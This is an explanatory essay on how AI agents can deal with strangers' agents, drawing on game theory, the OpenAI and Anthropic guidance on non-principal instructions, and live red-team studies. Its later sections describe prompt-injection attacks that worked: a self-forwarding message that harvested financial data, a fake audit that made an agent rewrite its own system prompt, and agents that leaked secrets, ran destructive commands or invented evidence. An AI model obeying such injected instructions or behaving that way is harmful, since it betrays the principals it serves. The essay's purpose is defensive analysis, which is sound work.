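# How an agent should deal with unknown and possibly hostile agents

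## The problem of meeting an agent whose principal is unknown

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. Most today run on large language models. Firms use them to buy supplies, answer customers and book freight, and they have begun to meet one another. When two agents meet, each may be unable to tell whom the other works for. People have always had this problem with strangers, and much of what economists, diplomats and network engineers have learned about it also applies to software.

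An agent that buys packaging for a manufacturer receives a message from an agent it has never dealt with. The sender says it acts for the manufacturer's regular cardboard supplier, offers a discount on the next order, and asks for the past year's order data to work out the terms. The message could be genuine, since a supplier that knows its customer's orders can plan production better. But a rival supplier would also want the data, and so would a fraudster who wants to send convincing invoices. The purchasing agent has to decide how to respond, and it cannot tell from the text alone which of the three the sender acts for.

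### Principals, strangers and enemies

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for and takes instructions from. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, adds that the principal ultimately answers for what the agent does. If the principal is unknown and the deal goes wrong, the manufacturer therefore has nobody to complain to.

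An unknown agent, or stranger, is one whose principal, intentions or track record the other side does not know. Not knowing any one of these is enough to make the agent a stranger. For example, the purchasing agent might confirm that the message came from the supplier's systems but still not know whether somebody has broken into them.

A hostile agent uses the encounter to harm the other side's principal. Its principal may have set it to steal, or an intruder may have taken over an honest firm's agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a security design for agents that work across organisations, covers both cases. Its list of threats includes outside attackers, compromised agents, stolen certificates and prompt injection, in which a language model follows planted text as if it were an instruction. An agent that only bargains hard is not hostile. The supplier wants a higher price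 than the manufacturer does, but both gain from a sale. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think that in the vast majority of real strategic encounters the parties' interests overlap but do not coincide.

Etiquette here means the shared expectations, including politeness, that agents use to interpret each other's conduct. If every sales agent opens by naming its firm and giving a reference, one that refuses to do so gives others a reason for suspicion. Few such expectations exist yet among AI agents. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that behavioural norms, a "social contract" for AI agents, could prevent many of the problems that arise when agents interact. Without such norms, the purchasing agent can't tell whether a request for a year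 of data in a first message is ordinary practice or a warning sign.

### Requests, claims and offers

The supplier message contains a claim, an offer and a request, and each can be sound or unsound regardless of the others. The claim is "I act for your supplier", which is already either true or false, and evidence can count for or against it. The offer of a discount is a promise about the future, which the sender can break even if it has told the truth about its identity. The request for order data should be judged by whether the sender has any standing to ask and whether the manufacturer would want the agent to comply.

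It is easy to confuse whether a sender is who it claims to be with whether its request should be granted. Even a real supplier may have no business seeing what the manufacturer pays other firms. A sender that lies about its identity may ask only for the address of the loading dock, which is already posted on the building, so sharing it would reveal nothing private.

### Four ways to respond

The purchasing agent can adopt default suspicion, treating the sender as untrustworthy until the sender shows otherwise. It then ignores the discount and sends nothing. Security engineers tend to favor this approach. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* sets the goal that every request should come from a known agent and every action should have permission, so a request fails if the agent sending it is unknown.

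The agent can verify the sender by contacting the supplier at the address already on file, or by asking for a credential, which is a statement about the sender that a third party has signed. Security engineers also favour verification, because without it a denied request would stay denied for ever. Verification delays honest suppliers and sometimes costs money.

Reciprocity means cooperating with agents that cooperate and withdrawing cooperation in proportion to any harm they do. The purchasing agent could release one month of figures, see whether a real discount follows, and then decide whether to release more. Game theorists have studied this approach for decades, most famously through tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Some AI developers have included a similar principle in the rules for their models, asking them to be courteous to other agents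 as long as those agents behave decently in return.

Finally, the agent can end the interaction. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance when their agents should do this, as part of a policy that covers which outside agents theirs may deal with, how much may be at stake, and what checks must come first.

A sensible agent will often start with one of these and move to the next in the same conversation. They all involve a guess about the stranger and a view of how bad a wrong guess would be. Game theory offers two simple models of this.

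### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the sender really is the supplier's agent, and the two agree to swap accurate order data for a real discount. Each can keep its side of the bargain (cooperate) or cheat (defect): the purchasing agent by sending made-up figures, the supplier's agent by taking the data and quoting the old price. Each has to choose before seeing what the other did. With the usual illustrative payoffs, the purchasing agent's first in each pair, the game looks like this:

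| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the standard notation, T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If the supplier's agent cooperates, the purchasing agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier's agent defects, the purchasing agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the purchasing agent a higher payoff either way, and the same is true for the supplier's agent, so if each maximizes its own payoff, both get 1 when they could have had 3.

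Many writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Nobody in this story is hostile. The supplier's agent cheats because cheating pays, and perhaps because it expects to be cheated too. Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any result in a mixed-motive encounter that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, and mutual defection fits that definition. So an agent that could reliably screen out every malicious stranger would still face the risk of conflict.

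Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give players a reason to cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on their draft, distinguished two cases that researchers still use. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each round instead brings a fixed chance of another, the players have no known last round from which to begin this reasoning.

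Call that chance the continuation probability, δ. Nash described a strategy now known as "grim": cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Against a grim player, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, which comes to 3/(1 − δ) on average over the whole relationship. Defecting at once earns 5, then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

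3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.9, keeping faith is worth 30 and cheating 14. If δ is 0.2, cheating wins by 5.25 to 3.75.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who each expect the other to defect will still defect in every round. The purchasing agent also does not know δ. A sender that plans to disappear once it has the data is playing a single round, even if it writes about a long partnership.

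### When a single deal is worth the risk

Often one side has to move first. The stranger requests the order data now and offers to apply the discount later, so only the purchasing agent is at risk. The economist David Kreps called this one-sided version the trust game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who, if trusted, decides whether to honour or abuse that trust.

Let p be the chance that the stranger is honest. Let G be what the purchasing agent's principal gains if it deals with an honest stranger, and L what the principal loses if the stranger turns out to be hostile, both measured against not dealing at all. Dealing is worthwhile on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

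pG > (1 − p)L.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L/(G + L).

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, credits the rule to the sociologist James Coleman, who stated in 1990 that one should trust when the odds, p/(1 − p), are greater than L/G.

Suppose the discount would save the manufacturer $1,000, and giving the order data to a dishonest sender would cost it $9,000. Then G = 1 and L = 9, in thousands of dollars, and the threshold is 9/10. The purchasing agent should send the data only if it is more than 90% sure that the sender is honest. It is plausible for the loss from sharing data to be several times larger than the gain. As Reid and colleagues point out, once an organisation has sent data to another, it cannot undo the transfer or control what happens next.

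The psychologist Morton Deutsch thought this imbalance made a choice one of trust. In his definition, quoted in eCampusOntario's *Trust Systems Pioneers*, a person faces an ambiguous path whose outcome depends on somebody else, and the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. Here that means L > G, which puts the threshold above one half, so an agent can be more likely honest than not and still fall below it.

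The agent can err by trusting an enemy, which loses it L, or by rebuffing a friend, which forgoes a gain of G. Suppose L = 9 and G = 1, and the agent receives a hundred such messages, 80 of them honest. Accepting them all gains 80 and loses 180, a net loss of 100. Refusing them all breaks even, though the agent misses 80 real discounts. If 95 are honest, accepting them all yields 95 − 45 = 50, which is better than refusing them all. The best response to a message therefore depends on what share of similar messages are honest.

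One error is also easier to see than the other. A stolen order book eventually shows up as a forged invoice or a lost contract, but the accounts don't record a discount that the agent never took up. A firm that tunes its agent only on recorded losses will therefore tend to make it more suspicious than the threshold warrants.

The purchasing agent can partly control the threshold by choosing what to put at risk. If it sends only one month's volumes, with the prices removed, L might fall to 1 while the discount is still available, and the required confidence would drop from 90% to 50%. If L falls to 0.25, the required confidence is 20%. The agent can therefore have good reason to share a delivery date with a stranger it should not trust with the whole order book.

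The weak point of the rule is the probability p. James complains that models of this kind take p as given without explaining where it comes from, and that they treat "do not trust" as the end of the game when a real principal could monitor, insure or sue. In James's own model, the principal knows roughly how honesty is distributed among the agents it might draw but not which sort it has drawn, and it may pay to monitor. Monitored agents are more likely to keep their promises, so p depends partly on the stranger's character and partly on how the principal sets up the deal. An AI agent that meets a new kind of counterpart on the open internet mostly has to guess at even the rough distribution.

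### Why the question is practical now

Reid and colleagues sort encounters between agents into three tiers by the minimum governance the two sides share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, such as when the purchasing agent hears from the manufacturer's own warehouse agent, and trust is based on knowing where the agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of an online marketplace, and members are trusted because of those rules or because the operator vouches for them. In open environments, nobody governs both sides, so distrust is the default. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any counterparty there may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears.

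Their reason is that only behaviour is left to judge by, and a hostile agent can fake good behaviour for a while. The experiments they cite suggest that language models are poor at spotting this. In a benchmark that has models play the party game Werewolf, the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent people. In a study of group debate, adding one persuasive adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Unlike Werewolf players, the purchasing agent does not even know whether anyone is lying to it.

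Hammond and colleagues worry about the harm that universal distrust can do. Agents can persuade and deceive, and their owners can create or delete them at will, so by default they may "garner little trust" from people or from each other. Many deals that would have benefited both sides could then never happen. The Australian advice means acting as if p were low, which is sound when L is large and irreversible but wasteful when little is at stake, such as when a stranger asks for a delivery date.

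In business, agents acting for strangers still rarely deal directly with each other. When Gradient Institute consulted firms in mid-2026, most of those with outward-facing agents kept them to narrow, scripted jobs. But agents from the company Pactum already negotiate for Walmart with people at its suppliers, and since January 2026 some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an agent to pay for purchases through Mastercard.

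A firm can also enter the open tier unintentionally. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed for human customers or suppliers becomes a different kind of system as soon as one of them uses an agent, and no one can force that agent to disclose that it is one. A manufacturer that built its purchasing agent to correspond with human sales staff may already be dealing with strangers' agents in the same inbox.

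## Requests from a stranger: who has authority to instruct an agent

A human buyer can easily tell a stranger's letter from the boss's orders because they arrive by different routes, but a language model receives both as text. Before each step, the software around the purchasing agent combines the manufacturer's instructions, the conversation so far and any new messages in the inbox into one text, and the model works out its next action from all of it. If a stranger writes "send the past year's order data to this address", that sentence looks much like one the manufacturer could have written.

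Developers try to keep the two apart with labels. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, each message is labelled with a role that shows whether it came from OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. The application assigns the role, so a stranger cannot get the developer's role by claiming to be the developer. But when a user pastes an email into a question, the email gets the user's role too. OpenAI therefore urges developers to mark off outside text with special formatting, and warns that without it, planted instructions may be extremely hard for a model to distinguish from the developer's own.

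A correct label helps only if the model acts on it, which models learn to do imperfectly in training. According to OpenAI's August figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an agent processes worked 3.77% of the time. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to hidden ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

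A stranger's email falls in the hidden-attack category, where 2.87% of attacks still succeed. If attempts were independent, a sender would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 tries (0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50) and about a 95% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that failed once will probably fail again, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 24 tries.

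### Instructions as information

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have adopted the same basic rule that an agent should treat instructions from anyone who is not a principal as information. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes nearly the same wording from the 2024 first edition of OpenAI's document.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives an invoice marked "pay by Friday". The agent now knows that the sender wants its money by Friday. If the manufacturer has told the agent to pay valid invoices on time, and this one is valid, the agent should pay by Friday because the manufacturer's instruction requires it. The invoice only supplies the date. If the invoice also contains an instruction to delete the agent's record of the order, the agent has learned that the sender wants records deleted, which is worth reporting to the manufacturer.

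A principal can also give an outsider limited authority. The manufacturer might tell its agent to follow the carrier's instructions about labelling pallets, and the carrier can then direct the agent only on labels. OpenAI illustrates this with a shop's customer-service assistant. The developer has told it to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences but to ignore anything in them that would change the substance. The customer's preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should add the thank-you line but still charge for shipping.

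### Anthropic's rules on other agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. An agent bargaining on another person's behalf is a non-principal, even if it is another copy of Claude, because a party's status depends on its role in the conversation. When one copy of Claude hands out work to others, it acts as their operator or user, but it treats the results they send back as information, not instructions.

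*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, web edition) separates the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests it should give weight to. A stranger may be in only the second group. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the person on the other side but not represent their interests.

Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to other AI agents as long as they "maintain basic courtesy also". Claude need not follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion if it becomes clear that they are adversarial or mean harm. A stranger's behaviour therefore affects how courteously Claude treats it but doesn't give it authority over Claude, so Claude should refuse a polite fraudster's request, and do so politely.

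The honesty standard is stricter than most human bargainers would accept. According to Askell and Carlsmith, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may keep things to itself. The purchasing agent could therefore decline to reveal its highest price but could not invent a rival bid. One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that helps in one deal can damage trust in all the others.

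Claude should also assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and doubt unverified messages that claim otherwise. If text in the user's part of a conversation claims to be from the operator, Claude should normally give it no more trust than it would give the user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more careful. In Anthropic's example, the operator has allowed Claude to swear, and an unverified note then tells it not to. Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing if the user asked.

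The trust threshold, L/(G + L), explains why this is sensible. If obeying a forged note does no harm, L is zero and so is the threshold, so it hardly matters who wrote the note. But obeying some requests for caution can do a lot of harm. "Suspend all payments to your cardboard supplier until further notice" sounds prudent, but a rival supplier would have a motive to send it, and a purchasing agent that obeyed could bring the factory to a halt. A safer test, implicit in the swearing example, is whether the agent would do the same for somebody with no special authority.

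Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, except where a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. A stranger's orders seem to fit this exception well. If Claude obeyed strangers who argued well enough, strangers would have good reason to improve their arguments. It therefore makes sense for Claude to be firm about who can give it orders and to use judgment about the tone of its reply.

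The same outside agent can be a non-principal in one conversation and a principal in the next. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent visits the supplier's website and messages a sales assistant that runs on Claude. The purchasing agent is now a user, and by default Anthropic has Claude treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. The sales assistant should therefore follow the agent's reasonable instructions within the limits the supplier has set. A firm that passes outside agents' messages to its assistant as user messages gives those agents some authority, perhaps without meaning to.

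### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The 2025 edition has five levels with authority and a sixth category with no authority. The examples here are for the purchasing agent.

| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Never help to build weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Rules for one particular product |
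| Developer | The firm that built the application | Buy only from approved suppliers |
| User | The person using it | Reorder boxes for March |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Tone and style |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments, the model's own earlier messages | The stranger's email |

Somebody else's agent has no row of its own. If the developer sets things up properly, that agent's messages reach the model as tool output or quoted text and have no authority. But OpenAI also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. A developer who takes that literally and passes on strangers' emails as user messages gives the strangers a user's authority, which is two rows higher.

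The model can follow some instructions in a text even though the text has no authority. It should ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and follow those that its principal clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. Trust should also depend on the source. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

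Even when a principal has expressly given a source authority, the model should keep checking that the source's instructions are plausible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security updates on the company's internal wiki. An intruder has altered the page to add instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm, because the user delegated authority to the IT department and someone else may have edited the page.

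OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address. The new edition reorganises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, but keeps the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

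Some of the changes do affect dealings with strangers. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, whereas the old edition treated it as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal. A new note bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already permit.

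*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) describes a new example in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. The standing instruction to pay still applies, but the agent asks because its principal gave that instruction with the old account in mind.

Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as a description of character, and thinks the gap between them has widened. But the two companies give almost the same guidance on a stranger's instructions. OpenAI gives more detail on which embedded instructions a model may act on, and Anthropic gives more on how to treat the agent that sent them. Both concede that their models do not always behave as described.

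### Obedience to strangers in two live tests

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe giving six agents real tools and inviting people to misuse them. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes honestly and sometimes trying to break them. Most of the researchers were "non-owners", people with no administrative authority over the agent they were talking to.

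The eleven main case studies include agents that complied with non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and believed someone posing as the owner. In one case, an agent asked to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. It did not reliably check that the secret was gone. This shows that a request for caution can do harm, because the agent lost its email and may not have protected the secret.

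In five further cases, agents in the same small group resisted, and the attempts failed. The agents recognised a broadcast message as a policy violation, refused to help forge email, and would not tamper directly with data files that they were supposed to reach only through an approved interface. They also rejected a social engineering attempt and warned one another about suspicious requests concerning their configuration files.

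The agents' behavior is not a sound basis for ranking their underlying models. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All the Kimi agents shared one Discord server and both Claude agents shared another, so any difference between the groups could come from the model or from the people and other agents on each server.

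The study's eleven cases were selected, so they don't give a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The cases show that an agent can obey a stranger, but not how often. The set-up was also unusually permissive, since the agents could rewrite their own instructions, and few firms would let a purchasing agent do that. Most of the strangers were people, so the study is weaker evidence about how agents respond to each other.

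Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers a situation closer to the purchasing agent's. The team tested a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal and using a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 families. The agents could post on a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. They had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests, and a voting system gave each a reputation.

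In the first test, the team sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that asked for its principal's private financial data and told the agent to forward the message. All six agents in the test group complied, clearly failing to treat the instructions as information. The message came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The loop used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals.

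The second test relied much less on orders. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about another, then nudged a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up evidence of their own. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes.

In the third test, the attacker ran three accounts with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the same agent about a fake audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied, though they seemed to be checking carefully. One named five of its real correspondents and summarised its conversations with them. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else in a model's input.

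That last failure is worse than a single act of obedience because a stranger's words, once in the standing instructions, carry the principal's label from then on. Even a model that follows the chain of command perfectly will follow them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were vulnerable to the same problem because they could edit the files that their software fed back to them at every turn. A purchasing agent should therefore be unable to change its standing instructions in response to anything in its inbox.

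Microsoft Research did find early signs of resistance, with a small fraction of the agents adopting security habits that limited how far attacks spread. The first test involved only six agents, and some of the models were already old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current agent would comply. They are better evidence of what happens after an agent complies, because each agent that obeyed also recruited the next.

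### When the first message is the attack

Under Anthropic's wording, Claude can become suspicious of another agent if it becomes clear that the agent is hostile, but that can be too late. In Microsoft's first test, the opening message did all the harm, so an agent that waited for clear signs of ill will would have found them only in the messages it had already sent.

An agent that gives strangers no authority does not have to detect hostile ones, so suspicion isn't its first line of defence. It can read the relay message as information that somebody wants its principal's financial data, see that its principal hasn't asked it to share that data, and refuse without judging the sender's motives. Honest strangers lose little, because a real supplier needs to ask the purchasing agent for things but doesn't need to command it.

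Suppose an agent receives 100 messages asking for the order data, 20 of them hostile, and loses $9,000 each time a hostile one succeeds. If it obeys them all, it loses 20 × $9,000 = $180,000. If withholding authority cuts the hostile messages' success rate to the 2.87% that OpenAI measured for hidden instructions, the expected loss falls to 20 × 0.0287 × $9,000, or about $5,200. If the agent can also reach only one month's volumes, worth $1,000 to a thief, the expected loss falls to about $570. The effects multiply because withholding authority reduces how often attacks succeed, while limiting access reduces the loss from each success. The 2.87% is only illustrative, since OpenAI's test did not involve purchasing agents.

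The objection still applies to the fake audit, where the attacker did not need to be a principal. It only had to convince the agents that an audit was under way and that a cooperative agent would help with it. An agent can refuse all orders from strangers and still let them change its beliefs about what its own principal wants. The agent needs some doubt about such claims from the start, in proportion to what it could lose, because waiting until hostility is clear is too late. Anthropic's text allows for this, since it tells Claude to use context in deciding how to treat other agents, and to be sceptical of unreliable sources whether or not anyone has shown ill intent.

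### Three requests to the purchasing agent

Suppose the stranger who claims to act for the cardboard supplier first asks whether the factory accepts deliveries on Saturdays. The stranger has no authority to demand an answer, but the agent should give one, because the manufacturer wants suppliers to know when to deliver and a hostile sender could do almost nothing with the information. Refusing would be a mistake, and asking a manager first would be nearly as bad. Askell and Carlsmith count needless refusals and check-ins as real failures, and hold that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe.

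The agent should still track and limit how much work it does for any one stranger. Answering one small question costs a fraction of a cent, but the agents in Microsoft's relay spent their principals' money on a message that each could have seen as a harmless game. Forwarding a message to other firms' agents is also riskier than it looks, because the message then goes out under the manufacturer's name.

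Next, the stranger asks the agent to keep a loading bay free on Thursday for a trial pallet. The agent would have to turn away another delivery, at a cost of $300. If the stranger is honest, savings from the trial will leave the manufacturer $700 better off after that cost. With L = 300 and G = 700, the threshold is 300/1,000, so the favour is worth doing if the agent is more than 30% sure that the stranger is honest.

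Even if the request passes the threshold, the agent needs authority to spend the $300. OpenAI requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with its user, which covers what tasks it may pursue, what costs it may incur and when it must ask. If the manufacturer lets the agent commit up to $500 on trials, the agent can book the bay. Otherwise it should ask a manager, even if it is sure that the trial is a good idea. An honest supplier may then wait a day for an answer and lose the Thursday slot. The limit should not be too low. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions get into the habit of approving everything.

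Finally, the stranger asks for the past year's order data, the request that called for more than 90% confidence. Proof of identity, which a later section covers, would raise the agent's confidence but wouldn't settle whether the supplier should have the file. OpenAI tells its models to be wary of any counterparty that asks for more information than the task needs. To work out a discount on cardboard, a supplier needs to know how much cardboard the factory uses, but doesn't need a year of orders from everybody else.

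So the agent should decline to send the file, without pretending that no order records exist. It can reply that it isn't able to share them and pass the request to the manufacturer. If it is authorized to, it can also offer last month's cardboard volumes with the prices removed. A real supplier can use those volumes to quote a provisional discount while the manufacturer decides on the rest.

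## Claims, offers and threats: what a stranger's words are worth

Suppose the stranger accepts that it won't get the order data and sends a longer message. It repeats that it acts for the cardboard supplier, warns that boxes will be scarce next month, and promises 5% off an early order. Economists call this cheap talk, because the message took no real effort to write and doesn't bind the sender to anything. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be informative, though some economists consider them worthless. A listener who believes a falsehood will make a mistake, and if that mistake would also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a selfish reason to tell the truth.

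### When words alone carry information

Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability honestly and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance, Sally will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

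A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. "Our lorry is four metres high" is self-signalling, because a carrier that gives the wrong height gets its lorry stuck in the factory gate. "I act for your supplier" is not, because the supplier's agent and an impostor both want the purchasing agent to believe it. If every honest sender and every impostor would make the claim, a purchasing agent that was 80% sure the sender was honest before reading it should still be 80% sure afterwards.

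A further test for statements about the sender's own plans is whether the sender would still want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if it passes this test. "We will deliver at ten on Thursday" passes, because if the listener believes it and keeps the loading bay free, the supplier does best by arriving then. "Send the data and we will apply the discount" fails, because a sender that already has the data saves money by not applying the discount. A promise to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

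Theorists disagree about the value of messages that are self-committing but not self-signalling. Suppose two hunters can each go after stag or rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, but a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing because a hunter who makes it will want to keep it if the other believes it. It is not self-signalling because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, since he gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if the other hunts rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the promise is therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin find this argument reasonable but suspect that in practice talking would do a good deal to help both hunters choose stag.

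An agent could also ignore everything strangers tell it. This is always consistent with rational play, because a speaker whom nobody heeds has no reason to choose its words carefully, and listeners then have no reason to heed them. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Such default suspicion is wasteful where interests coincide. An agent that ignored the lorry's stated height, for example, would gain no protection from fraud and might damage the gate.

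### Why partly shared interests make messages vague

Most suppliers share some of their customers' interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk in such cases. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and it can reveal more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose the right number of pallets to stock before the shortage is between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and only the supplier's agent knows it. The manufacturer wants to buy exactly that number, and the supplier wants it to buy 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number bought and the number that side wants.

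If the purchasing agent believed exact figures, the supplier's agent would add 10 to the true one. If the purchasing agent learned to subtract 10, the supplier's agent would add 20. So exact figures are not credible, but a rougher statement can be. Let "low" mean fewer than 30 pallets and "high" mean 30 or more. The purchasing agent buys the middle of whichever range it hears, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the true figure is exactly 30, the supplier would like to sell 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so either word suits it equally well. Below 30 it prefers "low" and above 30 it prefers "high", so its agent has no reason to lie.

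With a bias of b pallets, the dividing line between "low" and "high" falls at 50 − 2b. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare derives this result and shows that no information can pass once the bias reaches a quarter of the range, here 25 pallets. Smaller biases allow more categories, each 4b pallets wider than the one below. If b is written as a fraction of the range, N categories are possible when 2bN(N − 1) < 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the maximum number of categories for four biases, and the last row comes from the lecture.

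| How many extra pallets the supplier wants to sell | Most categories its agent can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Talk also conveys no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss, or when the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, according to separate MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides. A fraudster who wants the order data is an example of the second case.

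The model assumes that the listener knows the sender's bias, which is its most awkward assumption for an agent dealing with strangers. The purchasing agent can guess how many extra pallets a real supplier would like to sell. But if the message came from a competitor that wants the factory to run out of boxes, the sender has the opposite bias and would lie by saying "low". An agent that doesn't know whom the sender serves can't tell in which direction to correct for it.

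### How language models talk and listen

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers believed more than they should have, even when they knew the sender's incentives.

Language models also reveal too much. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in the Sobel-Crawford game, over 39,569 calls. The models rarely used vague categories. They typically reported the true number plus their own bias, so with a bias of 10 and a true number of 40, a model would report 50. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The reasoning models could do better when the prompt gave the number of categories, naming a correct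 category in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias.

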